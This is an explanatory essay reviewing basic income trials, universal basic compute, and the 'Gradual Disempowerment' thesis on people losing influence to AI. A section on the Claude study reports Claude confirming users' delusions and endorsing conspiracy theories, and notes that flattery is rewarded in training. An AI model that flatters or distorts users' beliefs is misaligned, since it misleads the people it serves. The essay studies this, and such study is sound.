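Advocates often cite better results from other American pilots. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from Economic Security Project, a group that promotes cash payments, reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. Some of its evidence is participants' own accounts, and many of the pilots ran while the job market was recovering from the pandemic, when more people would have found work anyway. Randomised pilots avoid the second problem. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income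 Pilots* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised pilots, but only four of them had at least 500 recipients. The OpenResearch trial deserves more weight than most because it was large, lasted three years and kept 96 percent of its participants through the final survey.

Its health results were disappointing. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found large but short-lived improvements in stress and access to food. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, yet their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. Most of the money went on everyday spending. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*,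 doubt that the payments lastingly improved the finances of young, low-income households.

The payments also had little effect on recipients' political views and participation. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no change in political participation and almost none in political preferences. If anything, recipients came to see work as more important, and some evidence suggests they became more willing to make work a condition of government help. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* notes that the money came from charities. A government payment could affect voters more, because they can credit or blame politicians for it.

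### The German basic income pilot

More than two million people applied to join a German trial that began in 2021. Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for a basic income, funded the trial with private donations. The researchers compared 107 people who received 1,200 euros a month, tax-free, for three years with 1,580 who did not. At the start, all of them lived alone, were between 21 and 40, and had a net income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros a month.

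Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, found no effect on whether people had a job, and their data rule out a change of more than about five percentage points. Recipients reported working 1.3 fewer hours a week, the same drop as in the American trial. But in Germany the drop came from people who moved from full-time to part-time work, and with so few recipients it could be due to chance. If the state had paid for the scheme, it would also have lost about 94 euros a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or 8 cents for every euro paid out, though that estimate is similarly uncertain.

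The recipients felt much better, even after the payments ended. In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025) combined measures of mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose into one index. The payments raised this index by 0.38 standard deviations, and it was still 0.36 higher a year and a half after they ended. Recipients saved about 450 euros a month more than the comparison group, so many still had savings to draw on when the payments stopped.

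The recipients' reports about their work matched official employment records, and the recipients were no more likely than the others to support a basic income for everyone. Both findings are good answers to the concern that people paid by a campaign for basic income might exaggerate its benefits.

Bohmann and colleagues think the American payments did less for mental health because recipients shared them with their households, which averaged three people. Split equally, $1,000 is $333 each, whereas every German recipient controlled the whole payment. Germany also has near-universal health insurance and stronger protection for workers, so its recipients could spend more of the money on things they enjoyed. These explanations are reasonable, but the trials differ in too many ways to test them. For example, 94 percent of the German participants had paid work at the start, compared with 58 percent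 of the Americans.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly sends money to people's mobile phones. The researchers divided 295 villages at random into four groups, and the payments began in 2018. In 44 villages, every adult was to receive about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 villages they received about $500 as a lump sum. The remaining 100 villages received nothing.

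Abhijit Banerjee and his colleagues published results in 2023 that cover roughly the first two years. The payments did not reduce the total amount of work, but people moved from working for others to working for themselves, mostly in small businesses outside farming.

By then, people in the 12-year and two-year villages had received the same amount of money, but those who expected ten more years of payments had started more businesses. Many had joined savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the whole pot. If 20 people each put in $10 a month, one of them gets $200 each month, enough to stock a stall. A person whose payments will soon end is a less reliable member of such a club and has less to fall back on if the stall fails. The difference in new businesses is good evidence that short trials can underestimate what a permanent payment would do.

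### Whether the money made people freer

A basic income is supposed to let people refuse a bad job, move, study or start a business. The American and German trials measured many of these directly.

| Outcome | OpenResearch trial | German trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time between jobs | 0.8 months longer, against 7.8 months in the comparison group | No change in employment |
| Pay | No increase in hourly wages | No clear change in the pay people would require to take a new job |
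| Moving or changing employer | Moves to another job market up 1.8 points, from 12 percent | No clear change in moves to a new employer |
| Education and training | No significant change | Up 2.6 points, possibly by chance |
| Starting a business | More interest, no significant increase | No change in self-employment |

The Americans appear to have used the money to wait longer before taking a job, which is a form of freedom, but waiting did not get them a better one. Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, benefits, training, working hours and treatment by managers, and could rule out even a small overall improvement. The Germans applied for about one job every six months, compared with one and a half in the comparison group. They were also no more willing to quit, as both groups said they would leave if their pay fell by around 11 percent.

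One reason may be that each recipient was competing with many applicants who had no such payment. A warehouse that can easily fill a post at $17 an hour has no reason to offer $18 to someone who can afford to turn the job down. If every applicant received $1,000 a month, the warehouse might have to raise its offer or improve the shifts. Or it might be able to pay less, because its workers could live on lower wages. Bernhard and colleagues show that economic theory allows either result, and a trial with 107 recipients cannot show which would happen across a country.

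The German recipients felt more in control, with a sense of autonomy 0.32 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average recipient felt more autonomous than about 63 percent of that group, compared with 50 percent if there had been no difference. When asked an open question about what the money had changed, a quarter of the recipients mentioned greater freedom and 72 percent mentioned financial security. For most recipients, having savings seems to have mattered more than changing jobs.

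### How far the payments are from a wage

All of these payments were far below a typical full-time wage. The table compares them with approximate median pre-tax earnings at the time.

| Payment | Amount per year | Median full-time earnings | Payment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's dividend in 2025 | $1,000 | $62,000 (United States) | 1.6% |
| OpenResearch trial | $12,000 | $55,000 (United States) | 22% |
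| German trial | €14,400 | €44,000 (Germany) | 33% |

The comparison understates the German payment's value to recipients because the payment was tax-free. It equaled 62 percent of their previous take-home income. In the Kenyan villages, where most people had no regular wage, each adult received about $274 a year, or roughly 15 percent of national output per person.

Larger payments to everyone would also need funding. Paying about 270 million American adults $12,000 a year each would cost $3.2 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collects. Paying them the median full-time wage would cost nearly $17 trillion, over half of everything the country produces. Donors funded the trials, so nobody had to pay higher taxes, and too few people received money for it to push up rents or prices.

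The American and German recipients also knew that their payments would stop after three years. That made leaving a career risky, and people in the American trial looked harder for work in its final year. A payment for life might lead many more people to quit. Alaska's dividend has no end date, but it is too small to show whether this would happen. The Kenyan payments are the closest to a lasting income for a whole community, though they go to villages where farming and informal trade are common.

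All of these studies took place where employers still needed people. They measure how many people choose to work less, which matters because it reduces governments' tax revenue. If AI did most of the work, a drop in hours would do little harm to the economy, and the harder question would be how people live without a job to return to. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that the German recipients benefited partly because they kept working, since a job provides a daily routine, company and status. The same payment might do much less for someone who had lost these.

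Some economists would therefore offer people work as well as money. EconFIP's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by researchers who helped evaluate the German trial, considers basic income alongside job guarantees, under which the state offers a job to people who cannot find one. A guaranteed job could restore the routine and companionship of work, but it would do less for people's status if everyone knew that a machine could do the job better.

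### Cash or public services

A government with $1,000 to spend on each person could pay for services instead of handing out cash, which works better when a few people have very large needs. Suppose one person in a hundred needs a $100,000 operation. If the government gives all hundred people $1,000, the patient is still $99,000 short. If it spends the same $100,000 on hospital care, the patient gets the operation, and the other 99 know they would get one too if they needed it. People could use their cash to buy insurance, but private insurers prefer healthy customers and charge sick ones more where the law allows it.

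The American health results support this argument. Sarah Miller, who led that study, told Route Fifty (2024), in *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health*, that governments wanting better health should "start with the policies that are actually about health". Alaska has to choose between cash and services every year. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD, vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025) reports that the dividend was among the largest items in the budget, even after legislators had significantly cut services.

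Cash is better when people's needs differ in ways that officials cannot easily see. A free bus pass is useless to a carer who cannot leave home, while $100 would pay for a few hours of help. Cash for everyone is also hard to get wrong because officials don't need to check incomes. Robodebt's false debts came from such checks.

The German trial suggests that cash payments and public health care work best together. Its recipients could save, travel and see friends partly because they did not have to spend the money on medical bills. A government that closed hospitals to pay for a basic income would remove one likely reason the German payments did so much good.

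### A share of computing power

In 2024 Altman suggested another possibility, a "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a share of the computing power that runs an advanced AI model and could use it, sell it or give it away.

If people can freely sell their monthly share of computing power, it is nearly the same as cash. Suppose each share sells for $50. A tenant who is behind on her rent can sell hers for $50. A designer can use hers to produce work worth $200, but she could have done the same work by buying that computing power with $50 in cash. If people could not sell their shares, the tenant would be worse off than with cash, and the designer would be no better off.

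A share of computing power is better than a fixed sum of money if the price of computing power rises. If AI becomes so valuable that the same share sells for $500, its owner can use it or sell it at that price, while someone with $50 can afford only a tenth as much. A share would also help if companies kept their best models for favoured customers, because money alone would not buy access. But the price could just as easily fall as chips improve, and if computing power became almost free, selling a share would not raise enough to pay the rent.

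A recipient of computing power would also depend on the company that runs the data centre, which could change the model, restrict its use or close an account by mistake, much as ride-hailing platforms have done to drivers. A law could give people a right to appeal and to move their share to another provider. Even so, cash is a safer way to cover basic needs such as food, and access to computing power makes more sense as an addition to it, like a public library. No trial appears to have compared the two.

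## Whether people keep their influence when their work is not needed

Cash payments could replace some of the wages people lose to AI, but recipients would depend on a government to keep paying. Alaska's legislators set the dividend that the state pays residents each year, and they answer to those residents, whose work the state needs. If machines did that work, residents could still vote, but threatening to strike or move away would have little effect.

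Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tries to seize power, and that this loss could plausibly end in human extinction.

### The argument step by step

1. Firms, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
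2. People influence them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because nothing works without them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a belief spreads only if people pay attention to it and repeat it.
3. AI can increasingly take over these roles. Firms and governments that use it will tend to outcompete those that insist on using people.
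4. As firms and governments come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them. AI may also make them better at pursuing profit or power in ways that harm people.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that needs few workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and the laws it obtains can increase its profits.
6. If the losses accumulate, people may end up unable to obtain resources or change important decisions.

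People can lose their influence without anyone intending it. A manager who replaces a clerk to save money and a minister who buys surveillance software to reduce crime may both have good reasons.

The argument depends most on the second step. A president who orders the army to fire on a peaceful crowd needs thousands of soldiers to obey. If enough of them refuse, the order fails, whether or not it is legal. A president with armed drones might need only a few dozen technicians. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that governments expanded education and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

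Culture has had a comparable safeguard. A movement that ruins its followers eventually loses them, which limits the harm its ideas can do. AI systems could keep those ideas in circulation by writing, recommending and repeating them, even if the movement had few human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable and may even become richer, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. For example, a household's income might double from $50,000 to $100,000 while its rent, food and heating rise from $30,000 to $120,000. The household could not afford these necessities, even if entertainment and medical advice cost almost nothing.

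### Why one safeguard may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI companies and paid citizens to make up for lost wages, people would become more dependent on the state just as the state became less dependent on them. Suppose taxes linked to work bring in 75 percent of a government's revenue, roughly the American federal figure. If a tenth of workers go on strike for a year, the government loses about 7.5 percent of its revenue. If AI profits have reduced that share to 20 percent, the same strike costs the government 2 percent. The government could also threaten to stop the strikers' payments.

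*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post by one of the paper's authors, argues that critics keep shifting the problem from one safeguard to another. They rely on the state to protect people's incomes, on democratic values to protect the state, and on the economy or the law to protect those values. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all of these safeguards weaken when society needs people less.

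The size of the risk depends heavily on whether safeguards tend to fail together. If three safeguards each had a 20 percent chance of failing independently, the chance of all three failing would be 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a common cause always made them fail together, it would be 20 percent. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect linked failures but do not estimate how strong the link is. Several weakened safeguards might still be enough to preserve people's influence.

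### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI wealth with oil wealth. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens because it does not need to tax their work. Drago and Laine expect artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) to make companies and governments stop depending on ordinary people in the same way.

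Drago and Laine expect the change to start at the bottom of large office-based firms. Suppose an AI system does a junior employee's job better for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. Most firms would keep their junior staff at first but stop hiring new ones. As the systems improved, firms would lay off junior employees and then managers, until only the top executives remained. Some boards might eventually replace the executives too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement" and acknowledge that regulation, unions or high costs could slow it.

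The payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues fits the beginning of this story, since employers have hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI while mostly keeping their existing staff. It does not show that the later stages will follow, although AI agents' rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index makes them more plausible.

### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists have argued for years about whether oil harms democracy. Many studies found that oil-rich countries were less democratic, but Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such effect from dependence on oil and minerals. They objected that earlier studies mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Denmark, but the two also differ in history, religion and neighbours. Haber and Menaldo therefore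 tracked whether each country became less democratic as it grew more dependent on oil, using data that eventually covered 1800 to 2006.

Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and models in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but they find that oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured much of the oil profit that foreign companies had been taking. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviews the wider research and finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross is a party to the dispute, so his review is not neutral, but the change in the 1970s is a plausible reason why a study of two centuries could miss the effect.

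If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. AI profits now go mostly to private companies. A government that owned half of those companies, as Senator Sanders proposes, would look more like a modern oil state than one that only taxed them. This resemblance is a reason to keep a public fund out of the government's direct control. It is a weaker reason to reject public ownership altogether, because the evidence is mainly about the survival of dictatorships rather than the collapse of established democracies.

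Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in its national fund. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) also lists it, with Botswana, among the resource-rich countries that have done well economically. But Norway still needs its people to pay income tax, run the hospitals and serve in the army, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a country stops needing them.

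Qatar comes closer to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people are comfortable but have little say. Foreigners make up roughly nine tenths of its population and do most of the work. Its citizens receive free health care and education and often hold well-paid government jobs, but the emir has most of the political power. Qatar was not a democracy before it became rich, however, so it does not show that wealth took power away from voters.

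Research on oil revenue supports a fairly modest warning that AI revenue could help existing dictatorships survive, while strong democracies may cope with it. AI could still do more political damage than oil because it can replace soldiers and officials as well as tax revenue.

### Votes and property without bargaining power

Arbel and colleagues respond to the fear of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people will keep their votes and formal authority, but that real power will move to automated processes that do not need people.

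Many democracies treat retired people well even though they do little paid work, which is good evidence for the value of votes. Britain, for example, normally raises its state pension each year by inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest. But pensioners have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day, so workers also have reason to support generous pensions. A country in which almost nobody worked would lack that support.

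The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. Yet Parliament won its power openly, through a civil war and a revolution. Voters losing power to automated government would also have chances to notice and resist, at least early on.

Property could protect people too. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if wages disappear, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give that to people. The notes conclude that a few people would become extremely powerful, rather than that everyone would lose power.

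For most people the difference might not matter much. If all national income came from capital, and people owned capital as unequally as Americans now own equities, humans would still receive all of the income, but nine tenths of them would share 7 percent of it. Ownership also depends on courts and police. Unlike a worker, who can replace lost savings by earning more, someone who lives entirely on shares has no other income if the state takes them or stops protecting them.

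According to the notes, if developers made AI reliably do what people want, all humans losing power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure is only a guess, but the ranking seems right. The people who run governments and AI companies have strong reasons to protect their own positions. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not explain in much detail how they would lose those positions, and its argument is more convincing for people outside these groups.

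### Whose instructions the AI follows

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. People can be selfish and incompetent, so refusing to let a well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. Truthful AI advisers could warn leaders when competition is becoming dangerous. Cooperation is easier among these leaders because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate.

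*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that the most capable systems will probably come from companies and governments, which will decide whose wishes those systems follow. A tax office's AI could serve the tax office perfectly and still leave citizens worse off. Robodebt's software produced false debts while doing exactly what officials had specified.

The critic also argues, more persuasively, that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of better AI, whereas a sudden takeover may not. Kulveit and colleagues fear that by the time the harm is obvious, people may have lost the means to correct it. Both could be right about different institutions. A city that regrets automating its parking fines can hire people again, but once an army is automated, those in power may no longer have to listen if the public wants to reverse the decision.

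### Competition and resistance

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to prevent firms from keeping humans in charge. Suppose two shipping companies use the same AI, but one requires a manager to approve every route. If the manager delays each decision by an hour and rarely improves it, customers will move to the faster company. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this pressure is probably too weak to make people give up control entirely, since governments can regulate companies and few states lead in AI. A law requiring both companies to have a manager approve routes would remove the slower one's disadvantage.

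Competition can also help people, since companies that want customers have a reason to offer truthful AI. But this works only if customers have money and prefer the truth. To try to make the thesis convincing, the critic imagines about 20 leading developers and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for particular customers. In this scenario, most users choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, while those who insist on honest systems use AI less and slowly fall behind. The critic found this story more persuasive than expected.

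Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out conflict and organised opposition, which have often changed the course of a technology. Following the historian Alex Roland, Jedlička compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through. The expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrives.

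California's unions pressed Governor Newsom to sign a package of AI bills, and he signed most of the bills, though legislators had already weakened the one on automated dismissal. But the unions had influence partly because employers still need their members. Their success is a good reason to expect resistance now, but it is weaker evidence of what people could achieve if their work were no longer needed.

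Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and organise against it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence public opinion and the law. They give less attention to how opponents might succeed, so their account makes the outcome look more inevitable than their evidence justifies.

### What people hand over to Claude

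The best data on people giving up decisions to AI come from private conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the study appeared, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The study counts a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. The researchers could seldom tell from a single conversation what someone truly values, so they mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that the conversation could lead to disempowerment. The table gives Anthropic's published rates for the most severe category.

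| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude to tell her what is right | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user lets Claude make many of his personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. At the rate in the first row, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases.

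These figures are rough because another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. In a test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, and a "severe" rating counted as close when the human chose "moderate". About 1 in 245 conversations had moderate potential for distorted beliefs. If the model mistakenly gave a "severe" rating to even a tenth as many conversations, those mistakes would account for about half of the severe cases.

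Some users showed signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately. Others ended relationships because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. The true rates may be higher, since many people would not return to the chat to describe what happened.

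Users gave a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice, but not when they had adopted a false belief, probably because they still believed it. People who choose to rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer.

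Those ratings could make the problem worse if developers train AI to please users. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They gave it up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore leave the problem in place.

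In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started to leave ratings.

The study shows that some individuals rely on AI in ways they may regret, but it does not measure whether citizens are losing political power. How much a person relies on AI does not show whether her government responds to her. Someone who lets Claude write all her messages may still live in a country whose government obeys the voters. Sharma and colleagues describe the loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts as more permanent and structural than the reliance they studied.

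Sharma and colleagues imagine a resident who wants to save a forest but is too busy to write to the authorities, so she asks an AI to draft her comment. If the draft misstates her view, her comment works against her. If thousands of residents used the same AI, officials could get a false picture of public opinion. The study did not measure how often this happens.

### Ways to protect political influence

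Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, but they suggest limiting AI's autonomy in some areas and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. One way to do this could be reserving certain public posts for people.

Such a law should concentrate on jobs in which a refusal matters, such as those of soldiers, police officers, judges and election officials. Banning AI ministers such as Albania's Diella would achieve less, because the people who control the software hold the power. The law would also have to set minimum numbers of people. A general who commands 10,000 drones satisfies a rule that a human must be in command, but the drones replace 10,000 soldiers who might have refused an unlawful order.

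These limits would cost money, and a country that kept human soldiers might fear losing a war to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI mostly as a temporary measure that needs international agreement. Even so, reserving posts for people seems the most promising political remedy, because it preserves their ability to refuse as well as their right to be heard.

Citizens' assemblies would give people another way to be heard. A government selects residents at random, pays for them to hear evidence and asks them to recommend a policy. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the constitutional change the following year. An assembly could judge which uses of AI in government the public will accept, and its members would not need campaign money from AI companies. But most assemblies only advise. President Macron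 promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly "without filter", and his government then dropped or weakened many of them. A government could also easily steer an assembly that relied on the government's own AI to explain the issues.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that argue for individual people and keep up with fast automated negotiations. A delegate could read a 900-page planning proposal overnight and tell a resident that the plan would close her bus route. It could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. However, the Claude study suggests that people may prefer a delegate that flatters them, and Anthropic's market experiment suggests that people with a weaker delegate may not notice. If 50,000 delegates sent objections to a council, the council would probably use another AI to summarise them and could still ignore the summary. Delegates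 should therefore be independent of the company or office they negotiate with, and officials should have to answer the main objections in public.

Drago and Laine would also try to preserve people's economic value. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, and eventually to give everyone an AI that serves its user directly. They would also strengthen defences against AI disasters, so that fear of one does not become an excuse to concentrate power. Tools that help workers could usefully delay their replacement, but employers would have little reason to keep a human partner once an AI did better without one.

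All of these measures would work better if governments could tell how much influence people were losing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. They would also track the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Complexity is a poor measure by itself, because tax codes were hard to understand long before AI. Counting decisions can also mislead, because a firm could let AI make the 95 percent of its decisions that are trivial and keep the important 5 percent for people.

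### What would support or weaken the thesis

More useful evidence would come from cases in which people's interests conflict with those of a government or company that no longer needs them.

| What to watch | Would support the thesis | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Governments with growing AI revenue cut schooling and health care for people without work | They protect these services even when money is short |
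| Police and armies | Automated forces carry out orders that human officers had refused | Legislatures keep enough people in these forces to make refusal possible |
| Limits on AI | Governments abandon limits once they become expensive | Governments keep them for years despite the cost |
| Elections | A new government cannot change how automated systems operate | Voters can still replace or switch off systems they dislike |

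No single observation would settle whether people are losing influence, since a government may cut schools because of an ordinary recession. Existing trends are also hard to interpret. In the official series for American businesses, labour's share of output has fallen to a record low, and most of the decline came before generative AI. Kulveit and colleagues, however, describe labour's share of American output as stable at around 60 percent for over a century. If political influence depended closely on the labour share, American workers should already have lost some influence, and researchers could look for that loss now.

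Researchers could also follow each country as AI revenue grows, much as Haber and Menaldo did with oil. Suppose AI companies' share of a government's revenue rose from 5 to 30 percent over ten years. The thesis would look considerably weaker if the policies most voters wanted became law as often as before. It would look stronger if they became law much less often and countries with little AI revenue saw no such change. To have a baseline for comparison, researchers would need to start recording voters' preferences and the resulting laws before the revenue arrived.
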